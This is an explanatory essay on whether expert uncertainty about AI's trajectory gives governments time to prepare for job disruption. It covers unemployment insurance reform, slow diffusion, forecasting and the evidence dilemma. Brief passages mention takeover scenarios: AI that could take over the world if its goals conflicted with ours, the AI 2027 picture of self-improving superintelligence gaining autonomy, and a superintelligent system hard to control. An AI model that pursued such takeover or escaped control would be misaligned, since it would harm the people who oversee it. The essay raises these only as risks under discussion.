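# Does expert uncertainty about AI's trajectory give society time to prepare for disruption?

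## What is being claimed, and three ways to read it

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change how people work and how institutions run, but experts disagree widely about how soon and how much. Some commentators find that disagreement reassuring because, if specialists cannot say when disruption will come, governments, firms and workers presumably have time to prepare. Disruption here means change fast or large enough that people or institutions suffer serious losses before they adjust. Others conclude from the same disagreement that preparation should begin at once. Many preparations take years, so someone has to decide when to start them without knowing when disruption will come.

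One such decision came before the United States Congress in October 2026. American unemployment insurance pays temporary benefits to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. States run it within federal limits, so the size and length of benefits vary by state. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and three fellow Democrats introduced a bill to raise the federal minimum. They presented it as a safeguard against AI job losses, which have not yet appeared on a wide scale (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

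The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. Weekly payments would be at least 75 percent of a worker's average weekly pay in the best recent quarter, up to a state maximum. States would have to comply by January 1, 2028. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, Blake writes, and displaced workers who retrain could draw up to 26 more weeks. Other members of Congress have introduced their own bills, many for training programs, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net for workers* (2026). Wyden's bill is unlikely to pass because Democrats lack a Senate majority.

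A legislator who doubts that AI will soon eliminate many jobs can vote no and revisit the matter when unemployment rises. Wyden wants the system updated "before the next economic crisis". Neither knows when that crisis will come, and they disagree about whether this uncertainty is a reason to wait.

Wladawsky-Berger (2026), writing on a blog about innovation, gives the plainest version of the reassuring view. He grants that AI's course is uncertain but holds that "society has time to prepare and adapt". He was summarizing an editorial in The Economist, *Stop panicking about AI. Start preparing* (2026), which spoke of a "breathing space". Both pieces concede the uncertainty but base their case on how slowly new technology spreads. Neither piece treats the time as a reason to do nothing, and by May The Economist's *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) was urging governments to set up a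 safety net.

The slogan "uncertainty gives us time" can be read in three ways. The first is that nobody knows when disruption will come, so it is not close. The second is that the range of credible dates is wide, so there is probably some time. The third is that uncertainty itself slows adoption or keeps open choices that confidence would close.

### What people are uncertain about

Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* attributes the dispute over jobs to two separate disagreements, one about how capable AI will become and the other about how quickly it will spread through the economy. The effects are also uncertain, with forecasts ranging from a rise in unemployment of half a percentage point to an unemployment rate of 10 to 20 percent.

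These don't always go together. Suppose an AI system learns to process insurance claims as well as an experienced clerk. The insurer may still need years to trust it and rebuild its procedures. It may then dismiss its clerks, move them to other work or stop hiring new ones. Unemployment insurance matters most if the insurer dismisses them. Someone could have no idea when AI will match the clerk and still be fairly confident that insurers change slowly, which would be a reason to expect some time to prepare. Uncertainty about the effects also leaves room for worse outcomes. The economist Anton Korinek told Transformer that machines might learn newly created jobs more efficiently than people do, leaving displaced workers "nothing to switch to".

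More technical knowledge would not settle all of this. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the disagreement over whether advanced AI will transform society depends largely on beliefs about history and technological change. They call people who expect continued AI development to affect society profoundly "transformationalists", and people who doubt that it can or will "skeptics". Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think this transformation is inevitable, while weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it is likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but use different models. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can make useful forecasts that far ahead.

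On this account, the camps differ on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology (and whether anyone could recognize it), over what time span predictions make sense, and whether innovation will outrun the bottlenecks that hold it back. Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have argued for years about the third. Kurzweil sees exponential growth, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. The two curves look much alike on the way up. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 percent; Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 percent and still rising. Modis had called the number notional, but the case shows that forecasts can also err by expecting too little change.

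### Why ignorance does not make the date late

The writer Scott Alexander calls this inference from ignorance the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that "it'll be fine" because the situation is completely uncertain, which doesn't follow. Someone who has no idea when something will happen has no grounds for calling it either distant or near. The claim that disruption is at least ten years away is a forecast, and it needs evidence just as a forecast of two years does.

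Alexander was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, whose argument was about outcomes more than dates. Cowen held that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, that every particular AI future, including human extinction, is therefore unlikely, and that society should press ahead. He expected AI to upset most existing arrangements and did not think change was far off. Still, Alexander considered and rejected ways to repair Cowen's argument that have close counterparts in arguments about timing.

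One repair appeals to base rates. Major technologies have usually taken decades to change working life, so AI probably will too. This is a serious argument, but it relies on the historical record rather than ignorance, and its defender has to show that AI belongs in the same class as electricity. Alexander's example was an alien starship approaching Earth, which has no base rate. Another repair counts possibilities. Disruption could come in any of the next fifty years, so the chance that it comes in the next five is only one in ten. This assumes that every year is equally likely, which is itself a claim to know something about the timing. The last repair treats whatever nobody has proved as false. Alexander compares it with early assurances that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus passing between people, made before anyone had studied the question.

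The philosopher Toby Ord explains what this means for policy in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. A mayor hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year. Experts find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, and it probably will, but the mayor cannot act as if that were settled. In *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* (2026), the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, says much the same about AI and jobs, calling uncertainty about pace and scale "no excuse" for failing to enact policies that help workers. The mayor still has to decide what to do, because a 20 percent risk may justify an evacuation plan without justifying an evacuation.

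### What a wide range of dates implies

The argument from the odds is better because it measures uncertainty. A forecaster who cannot name a year can still divide 100 percent among many years according to how likely each seems, which produces a probability distribution. The forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to come before or after the distribution's median date. The 80% interval runs from the date by which the forecaster sees a 10 percent chance that the event will have happened to the date by which that chance reaches 90 percent. That leaves a 10 percent chance that the event comes before the interval and a 10 percent chance that it comes after.

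Ord's own forecast shows why a single number misleads. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. His median date for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now. Quoting only the median suggests that society has twelve years to prepare, and omits the roughly 1 in 5 chance he gives to such AI arriving within five years.

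A wide range of possible dates does not by itself give society time to prepare. Suppose two forecasters both have a median estimate of twelve years until disruption. One has an 80% interval of 10 to 15 years, and the other, like Ord, has one of 3 to 100 years. The less certain forecaster sees a 10% chance of disruption within three years, while the more certain one nearly rules that out. For the same median, more uncertainty raises the chance of having very little time as well as the chance of having a great deal.

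Anyone basing a decision on the odds therefore needs a distribution for the event they are preparing for, and an estimate of how long the preparation takes. For unemployment insurance, that event is large job losses, which may come well after AI reaches a given level of ability.

### The lead-time condition

Lead time is the period from the decision to start a preparation until it works. A preparation is ready in time only if

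**delay before starting + lead time < time until disruption.**

Unemployment insurance offers figures for the middle term. *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined eight states' efforts to replace the computer systems behind their benefits. Two states had finished, after about six years each. Five others planned to take two to seven years, and Ohio had not yet set an end date. The eight states are not a representative sample, but they show that passing a law can be much quicker than carrying it out. In the spring of 2020, Congress created three emergency benefit programs, but old computers contributed to slow payments as new claims peaked at more than 6 million a week.

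Delay can also build up without anyone choosing it. In 2023, GAO urged the Labor Department to measure how well states' systems perform against set standards, and GAO still listed that recommendation as open in April 2026.

Suppose now that a state needs six years to rebuild its system and that mass layoffs are eight years away. If it starts today, it finishes with two years to spare. If it first waits three years for clearer evidence, it finishes in year nine, a year too late. In practice the state does not know the date, so let it hold these invented odds:

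| Disruption comes in | Chance | Start now, ready in year 6 | Wait 3 years, ready in year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 20% | Too late | Too late |
| 8 years | 40% | In time | Too late |
| 20 years | 40% | In time | In time |
| **Chance of being ready** | | **80%** | **40%** |

"There is probably some time" is true here, since the state has an 80 percent chance of having at least eight years. But waiting halves its chance of being ready. If disruption comes in four years, even starting now is too late, and only a faster measure, such as a temporary rise in benefits, could help. The table leaves out costs, which are a reason to wait. A state that starts now may pay for capacity it does not need for twenty years, or design it for the wrong kind of job loss. It faces an evidence dilemma, a choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late.

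### Whether uncertainty can buy time

In the causal argument, uncertainty changes the terms of that sum. One mechanism, from The Economist's editorial, is that AI excels at some tasks and fails unexpectedly at others, so firms have to spend time working out where to apply it. This could well slow adoption. But managers' uncertainty about current tools is different from experts' disagreement about future dates, and the delay should shrink as the tools become more reliable. Good evidence for this mechanism would show that firms less sure of AI's performance adopt it later than otherwise similar firms, by a margin large enough to matter against a six-year lead time. Uncertainty might also speed up adoption, if a firm that cannot tell how far its rivals will get adopts early for fear of falling behind.

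Fisher and Severini argue that believing advanced AI is inevitable pushes companies and states to race for first place, which helps bring it about. They suggest that recognizing how hard its development is to predict would give governments and others more room to steer it. This is plausible, but their paper analyzes arguments and does not measure whether doubt has slowed anyone down. A more general version of the claim rests on option value, the gain from postponing a hard-to-undo decision until one knows more. That gain exists only while the option stays open. In the example above, the state that waits three years can no longer be ready by year eight.

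### Four views of what to do

Some, like Wladawsky-Berger, hold that slow adoption gives society time to adapt, provided it uses that time. Others hold that waiting for certainty means preparing too late. More than 200 economists took this view when they signed the statement announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), even though Korinek, one of its organizers, describes the profession as "driving in the fog" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026). A more cautious group would learn first and respond later, because urgency alone does not show which measure is right. The economics writer Noah Smith raised this objection to the statement in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*. The remaining view is that society must make time by slowing AI development itself, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he would support,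 according to The Economist's editorial.

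## The view that slow adoption leaves time to adapt

In late January 2026, The Economist argued in *Stop panicking about AI. Start preparing* that society had more room to adapt than some prominent people suggested, because a new technology takes time to get from research labs into ordinary offices. Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund, had warned of a "tsunami" in the job market, and Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, had said governments should ban layoffs if that would save society. The Economist noted that American white-collar employment had risen by 3 million since the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. It thought governments and firms could use the time to find out who was most exposed and help them. It was most concerned about back-office staff who follow scripts and young people whose first jobs consist of crunching data and summarizing reports.

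This argument depends on slow diffusion, and barely on uncertainty about AI's course. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first working versions into everyday use across an economy. If insurers could switch to AI overnight, the time to adapt would be gone, even if nobody could say when AI would match an experienced clerk.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, had already made that case at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its largest economic and social effects will take decades to arrive. The word is misleading, since their examples of normal technologies are electricity and the internet, both of which had large effects.

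### Four steps from the laboratory to the economy

On their account, researchers first invent a method, companies then build products with it, people and firms start using the products, and finally organizations, laws and habits adapt. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A new version of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is an invention. A legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion means persuading law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers.

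In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank that shares the essay's title, Narayanan says each step has its own measure. Benchmark tests measure methods, trials with working professionals measure products, surveys measure early use, and economic statistics measure adaptation. A record benchmark score therefore shows progress only in methods.

Narayanan and Kapoor see limits on invention. AI researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems. Computing power is expensive, and companies share less of their research than they used to. But Narayanan and Kapoor give these limits little weight because they think their conclusion holds even if invention becomes arbitrarily fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that readers who had grown more sympathetic to their view after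 a disappointing OpenAI release had misunderstood their argument. An impressive release should not count against their view either.

Turning a method into a product is slower because a system can be capable without being reliable. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of bar exam takers, but the exam mostly rewards recall. Preparing a legal filing takes judgment, and a system's ability to do it is much harder to test because there is no single right answer. A worse example comes from medicine, where the health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but a prediction is only useful before that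 happens.

Developers often discover such errors only through real use, and where mistakes could do serious harm, they can't simply release a product widely to find them. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades because developers had to test each improvement on the road before they could safely put more cars there. Office work presents a milder version of this problem. Much of an organization's knowledge is not written down, so an AI product may have to learn the work separately in each industry, or even in each firm.

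People then need time to learn what a product does well and to change how they work. A study found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this came to between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of work hours. They also note in the guide that nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. But use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. This complicates their argument, because at least part of the delay had come from the product's design, and the company could remove it with one update.

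The last step is the hardest to speed up because it often requires many parties to change together. Factory owners had to redesign their plants before they saw the benefits of electricity. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. Governments can speed this step up or slow it down. In 2000, the United States gave electronic signatures legal force, which helped online commerce grow. Delays in the last step also slow the earlier ones, because developers learn what to fix by seeing how a technology is used.

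### Where the delay protects people, and where it doesn't

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that benefits and harms arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than when developers build it. Even if a model can draft any contract, paralegals won't lose jobs to it until law firms rely on it. Before that happens, a firm's partners, clients and insurers, as well as the courts, can object or set conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worry less than most about how fast capabilities improve, and would rather work on the many decisions that come afterwards.

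This reasoning applies much better to jobs than to crime. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organizational adoption. Their separate argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders and on how well society prepares its defenses. They don't expect that transition to be smooth, and they say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. Slow diffusion is therefore not evidence that a hospital has years to secure its computers.

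Even for jobs, slow adoption gives uneven protection. The delays are longest where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are watching, as in medicine, driving and aviation. They are probably shortest in routine office work, which The Economist considered most exposed, because a mistake there usually does little harm and a colleague can catch it. Wladawsky-Berger cites figures from a companion article showing that the number of American insurance-claims clerks fell by 13 percent in about three years and the number of secretaries and administrative assistants by 20 percent, though the figures do not show how much of this AI caused. Employers can also stop hiring juniors because of what they expect AI to do, without redesigning any work. So some groups could lose their livelihoods to AI within a few years even if it takes decades to transform the economy.

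### Preparing without a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor describe gradual change as the median outcome and deliberately attach no probabilities to faster or slower ones. An insurer can price car accidents because there have been so many of them, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophes have no such record or model, so estimates of their likelihood are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. They don't think governments should base policy on these estimates.

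Their caution about the numbers is reasonable, but a state that needs six years to rebuild its unemployment insurance system cannot work out from a median of several decades alone how likely it is to finish too late. Toby Ord, faced with the same lack of data, preferred to state a rough distribution and plan for all of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor look instead for policies that depend less on the forecast, including ones that reduce the uncertainty. They want governments to fund research on how people actually use and misuse AI, since most safety research studies what the systems can do. They also want governments to monitor AI's use and failures, tell researchers what kinds of evidence would change a decision, and weigh what a policy would reveal along with its other effects. These steps would ease the evidence dilemma somewhat, because better evidence would arrive sooner than if governments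 simply waited for it.

The other aim is resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Building it takes advance work but doesn't require predicting which harm will come. Their examples include more technical expertise in government, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and support for a free press and fair labor markets. They call these "no regret" policies because the policies would help whatever AI turns out to do. Such policies are close to robust measures, meaning preparations worth making whether AI progress is fast, moderate or slow. Not everything on their list qualifies. Encouraging competition and openly available models would spread power more widely if AI is a normal technology, but they admit it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to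 reverse course.

But governments have done little of this so far. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American record on resilience underwhelming and blame decades of accumulated veto points and procedure. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among agencies, all of which come slowly. Yet Kapoor and Narayanan also rely on slow institutions to delay AI's effects. If every institution were equally slow, the delays might roughly cancel out. But a private insurer can probably adopt AI faster than a state can replace its benefits computers, and in that case slow institutions delay preparation more than they delay disruption.

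### The objection that AI could outrun the delays

Two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, a group including the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The scenario depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In the scenario, large numbers of superhuman AI researchers get more out of the same computers by monitoring experiments and stopping the unpromising ones early. Superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory, and people soon give AI systems more and more autonomy.

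If this is possible, the four steps may not limit AI as they limited electricity. Alexander was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had hardly mentioned self-improvement, which he considered central to the disagreement. *Lab vs. Life* (2025), an essay comparing the two outlooks, suggests how believers in fast progress might respond on the later steps. An AI that became extraordinarily good at programming might acquire general skills that carry over to other work, so it would need less practice in each industry. It might also adapt to jobs as they already exist. Factories had to reorganize around electric motors, but an insurer would have to change much less to use an AI system that can read the same files, join the same meetings and follow the same instructions as a clerk.

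Most firms might prefer to adopt AI carefully, but competition could force them to move faster. Startups, firms in lightly regulated countries, or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could take business from them until they followed.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the point about self-improvement by arguing that many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. No matter how capable a medical AI becomes, someone still has to run the trial, wait for patients to respond and persuade a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought in 2025 that AI researchers were nowhere near achieving self-improvement. They dismissed, as evidence about adoption, the popular statistic that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, because two months is too short for people to change how they work.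 But they accepted that instant access to new tools has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

Their essay cites steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies, which all once competed by neglecting safety until regulators made them bear the cost of accidents. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its license and was due to close, and Uber had to sell its notoriously lax self-driving unit.

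Uber's history therefore supports both sides. The company prospered in ride-hailing by ignoring taxi regulations, but failed at self-driving cars, where its errors could kill people. Claims processing looks more like ride-hailing. A wrongly refused claim can do harm, but it rarely makes headlines or leads to an insurer losing its license, so a careful insurer has less protection against a reckless competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is stronger for hospitals and airlines than for the offices where many of the exposed jobs are. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, though rivals may be least willing to wait there.

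The two sides still disagree about whether practical knowledge, permission and trust will stay scarce however capable AI becomes. Neither can settle this with examples of earlier technologies, because none of those could do research. In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong rather than slightly wrong. Anyone who schedules preparations based on their view could therefore be off by decades rather than a year or two.

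### What the position concedes by late 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) announced a new research organization in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. In their view, critics of the AI industry who concentrate on slowing capabilities make the same mistake as its chief executives, because both groups assume that a powerful enough AI would overcome every obstacle.

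Kapoor and colleagues barely discussed AI self-improvement in 2025, but it now comes first on their research agenda. They say they take it seriously and want early warning of it. Their first tests suggest that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such work and on tasks whose answers are easy to check. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, which is sensible because the failure of this year's agents is weak evidence of how long the gap will last.

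The tone about time has also changed. The three authors write that adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional change", and they grant that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, though they object to defending existing arrangements for their own sake. The original thesis allowed for faster progress in AI, so that progress does not contradict it. But the case that society has time now depends almost entirely on the later steps, and a critic who could show that AI was shortening those steps would have answered most of that case.

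### The Economist's second editorial

By then The Economist had changed its emphasis. In mid-May 2026, less than four months after telling readers to stop panicking, it told them to prepare for a jobs apocalypse. The employment figures had not prompted the change, since in both editorials it found no sign in them that AI was destroying many jobs, and in May it noted that employment in rich countries was close to record highs. A companion piece, *The jobs apocalypse* (2026), reminded readers that mass unemployment caused by AI would be unprecedented.

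The Economist's view of the technology had changed. AI models could handle much more complex programming than people had predicted a year earlier, the number of AI agents had risen sharply and businesses were spending far more on AI. The developer Anthropic was heading for annualized revenue of $50 billion by the end of June. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, this is evidence about invention, products and early adoption. It doesn't show that firms had got far in reorganizing, so The Economist could accept all of it and still expect that last step to be slow.

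It also set a lower bar for what would count as a crisis. In January it had worried about populism and a revolt by the young, but was somewhat reassured that office workers, unlike miners, do not live in company towns and should find new work more easily. In May it stressed that office workers have more political influence than factory workers. Perhaps 2 million Americans lost their jobs to competition from China between 1999 and 2011, it wrote, no more than in a typical month of layoffs in the United States. Yet those losses helped Donald Trump win the presidency and led to the highest tariffs since the 1930s. If a fairly small number of layoffs can cause that much political damage, governments have less time to prepare than the decades AI may take to reshape the economy.

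The Economist's proposed remedies expanded accordingly. In January it wanted flexible labor markets, an overhaul of education and firms that kept hiring and training young people. By May it was recommending wage insurance, which replaces part of the income people lose when they have to take a worse-paid job, and Danish-style help with retraining and finding work. It also favored taxes on unusually high profits, land, natural resources and inheritances, and was prepared to consider some public ownership of AI companies. It argued that the wage insurance, retraining and tax reforms would make the economy fairer and more efficient even without AI. It opposed slowing the technology both times, calling a halt by developers "a fantasy" in January and saying in May that inhibiting AI would be unwise.

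The larger change was in how The Economist treated evidence. In January it had cited calm labor markets as a reason for confidence, but in May it warned that governments would be too late if they waited for conclusive proof before building a safety net. Slow diffusion supports that warning. Economic statistics belong to the last of the four steps in Narayanan's list of measures, so they can look healthy when AI is already well advanced through the first three. A government that waits for unemployment to rise will therefore lose most of its time to prepare.

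## The view that waiting for certainty means preparing too late

On July 13, 2026, two months after The Economist told governments not to wait for proof, four economists released a short statement called *We Must Act Now*. They were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organization that tests AI systems. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

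According to the statement, AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. The risks include large-scale job losses, and the opportunities include much higher living standards. The statement urges economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now, both to understand the economics of such AI and to build institutions that steer it toward complementing people.

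Within days the statement had nearly 2,000 signatories, ranging from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. Axios attributed the broad agreement to the statement's "tight and vague" wording. The statement names no policy or deadline, and part of what it calls for is more research. The signatures therefore show that many economists consider preparation urgent, but not that they agree on what to prepare. Critics such as John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution attacked the statement on this point.

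In Stanford's release, Korinek argued for acting despite the uncertainty because AI may give societies only a few years to adapt, while steam, electricity and computers each gave them decades. He said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Korinek was on leave at the AI developer Anthropic at the time. PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders and Economists Call for AI Guardrails to Protect Workers* counted ten signatories affiliated with Anthropic and six with its competitor OpenAI. AI developers gain when people believe that their products will transform the economy, so Korinek's claim about speed needs support from outside the industry.

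Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate at New York University, also mentioned speed, but he added uncertainty as a further reason to act. Because nobody knows how large the effects will be or when they will come, he wanted an "all hands on deck" effort to steer AI. Cunningham said "we are driving in the fog", a line Lichtenberg had credited to Korinek. But drivers in fog usually slow down or stop, and none of these short remarks explains why uncertainty should favor acting over waiting for a clearer view.

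### What the argument assumes

Korinek's remark compresses an argument with three premises:

1. Disruption might come soon.
2. Preparing for it takes years.
3. The uncertainty about timing will probably last until disruption is under way.

If all three hold, a government that waits for experts to agree will respond late, with whatever measures it can put together quickly.

Someone can accept that disruption might come soon without thinking it likely. Some preparations take years, such as replacing the computers that run a state's benefits system, while others, such as temporarily raising benefits, can be much faster.

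Most of the weight falls on the claim that the uncertainty will last. If experts could agree eight years before mass layoffs, a state that needs six years to rebuild its system could safely do nothing until they did. In general, waiting for agreement is safe only if

**time between agreement and disruption > lead time.**

Waiting for certainty can therefore make preparation late even if the uncertainty ends before the layoffs begin. A six-year project will finish late if the uncertainty ends less than six years before the layoffs. Congress can pass a temporary rise in benefits quickly, so that would be late only if the uncertainty lasted almost until the layoffs began. The argument is therefore much stronger for slow preparations than for fast ones.

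### Why experts may not agree in time

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord warns that when experts disagree, a credible outcome is not a safe assumption. He expects many government ministers to ignore this warning by picking whichever credible date for AI suits them.

He also warns against delay. He concedes that waiting for uncertainty to lift sometimes works, but he considers this uncertainty "very unlikely to be resolved until the events are upon us". By then only knee-jerk responses will be left, so a government that delays has committed itself to some of the bluntest and least effective options. A mayor could take the 20 percent risk seriously and still make this mistake by waiting for tremors. If the tremors came a week before the eruption, the mayor could evacuate people along an existing road but couldn't build a new one in time.

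Ord mostly asserts that the uncertainty will last. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) offer better support for this claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review for the research organization RAND. They examined forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Some of the disagreement disappears when forecasters use the same definition, but people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues advise that "waiting for consensus is not viable", because the disagreement may persist until events settle it.

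Evidence can also accumulate without producing agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, worry that if each advance in AI is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. They suggest fixing a trigger point in advance, such as when AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. Sarma and colleagues also recommend concrete triggers for reassessing plans, but they are wary of having triggers set off a response automatically. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

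Researchers at Google DeepMind, however, argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that AI does not usually improve in large jumps as long as the resources going into it grow steadily. They think developers can put off work on some risks until the relevant abilities come into view, partly because safeguards are much easier to design once it is clear how those abilities arise. For severe harms, they still reject waiting for conclusive evidence, and they accept that progress may speed up, which would leave less warning.

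Gradual progress would undermine the argument most directly, though probably more for jobs than for weapons or cyberattacks. An insurer is likely to try AI on some claims before dismissing its clerks, so a government that tracked such trials would get some warning before unemployment rose. The argument still holds if that warning is shorter than the six years a state may need to prepare.

### The evidence dilemma

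*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of why evidence comes late. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. According to the report, the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, arises because AI's abilities change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act before they have enough evidence may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm.

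The delay is partly scientific, because developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and tests before release are a poor guide to how it behaves in use. It is also partly due to secrecy, because developers keep to themselves much of what they know about the data they used and the problems they found. Bengio and colleagues add that evidence alone would not be enough, since companies under competitive pressure may still put speed ahead of safety and governments may still be slow to adapt.

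The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that waiting could even "make mitigation impossible" if AI's abilities leapt suddenly. It also said that early warning systems might reduce the dilemma. Neither edition resolves it, and the 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani belonged to the 2026 writing group and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, so people who expect AI to spread slowly also helped produce that edition.

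MacAskill and Moorhouse use the dilemma to argue for preparing early. They are concerned with an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over research and produces a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They consider this more likely than not this century and think it may well begin within ten years. They write that anyone who waits for certainty about it will be too late, just as it is too late to buy home insurance once smoke is coming under the kitchen door.

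Their deciding premise is that much preparation costs little if it turns out not to be needed. Their example is an if-then commitment, in which an AI developer promises to adopt certain safeguards if tests reveal a dangerous ability. Until that happens, the developer pays for little more than the tests. But a homeowner buying insurance knows what a fire is, what the premium costs and what the policy will pay. A government preparing for AI job losses has to design its own protection, and could design it for the wrong kind of loss. The insurance comparison works best for preparations that would be useful anyway, such as a benefits system that can also cope with an ordinary recession.

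MacAskill and Moorhouse would prepare early where a problem will arrive before AI can help solve it, where training people or negotiating a treaty takes years, or where an opportunity will close. They think other preparation can wait. If AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, for example, spending more on searching by hand today has limited value.

Some opportunities to prepare depend on uncertainty and may be lost once it lifts. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the power that superintelligent AI brings to a 20 percent chance of having all of it. They could therefore agree to share that power while neither knows who will get there first, but afterward the winner would have no reason to agree. Unemployment insurance may be similar. Workers who cannot tell whose jobs AI will take all have a reason to support generous benefits, but those whose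 jobs turn out to be safe may be less willing to pay for them.

Other early measures would produce the missing evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that it is counterproductive to postpone rules requiring AI companies to be more open and accountable on the grounds that they are "not evidence-based", since these rules would help governments find out what is going on. This is the strongest case for acting early, because it holds even if a risk turns out to be small.

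*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes adaptive governance for measures that do more than gather information. Public bodies would act on the best evidence they have, state what they don't know, monitor the results and revise their rules. This limits the harm from mistakes if the decisions are easy to revise. A state can change the questions in an employer survey every year, but redesigning a benefits computer system midway through the project would delay it.

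### Why disruption need not be near

It is easy to hear "act now" as a prediction that disruption is close, but the argument doesn't need one. For the state with a six-year project, waiting three years makes a difference only if disruption comes more than six and at most nine years from now. In general, a delay does damage only when

**lead time < time until disruption ≤ lead time + delay.**

Suppose a forecaster expects disruption in about twenty years and sees only a 10 percent chance that it falls between years six and nine. Starting a six-year preparation project now is still worthwhile if the extra cost of starting early is less than a tenth of the harm that being ready would prevent. But someone who is sure that mass layoffs will come within two years has no reason to begin a six-year project to prepare for them, and should look for something faster.

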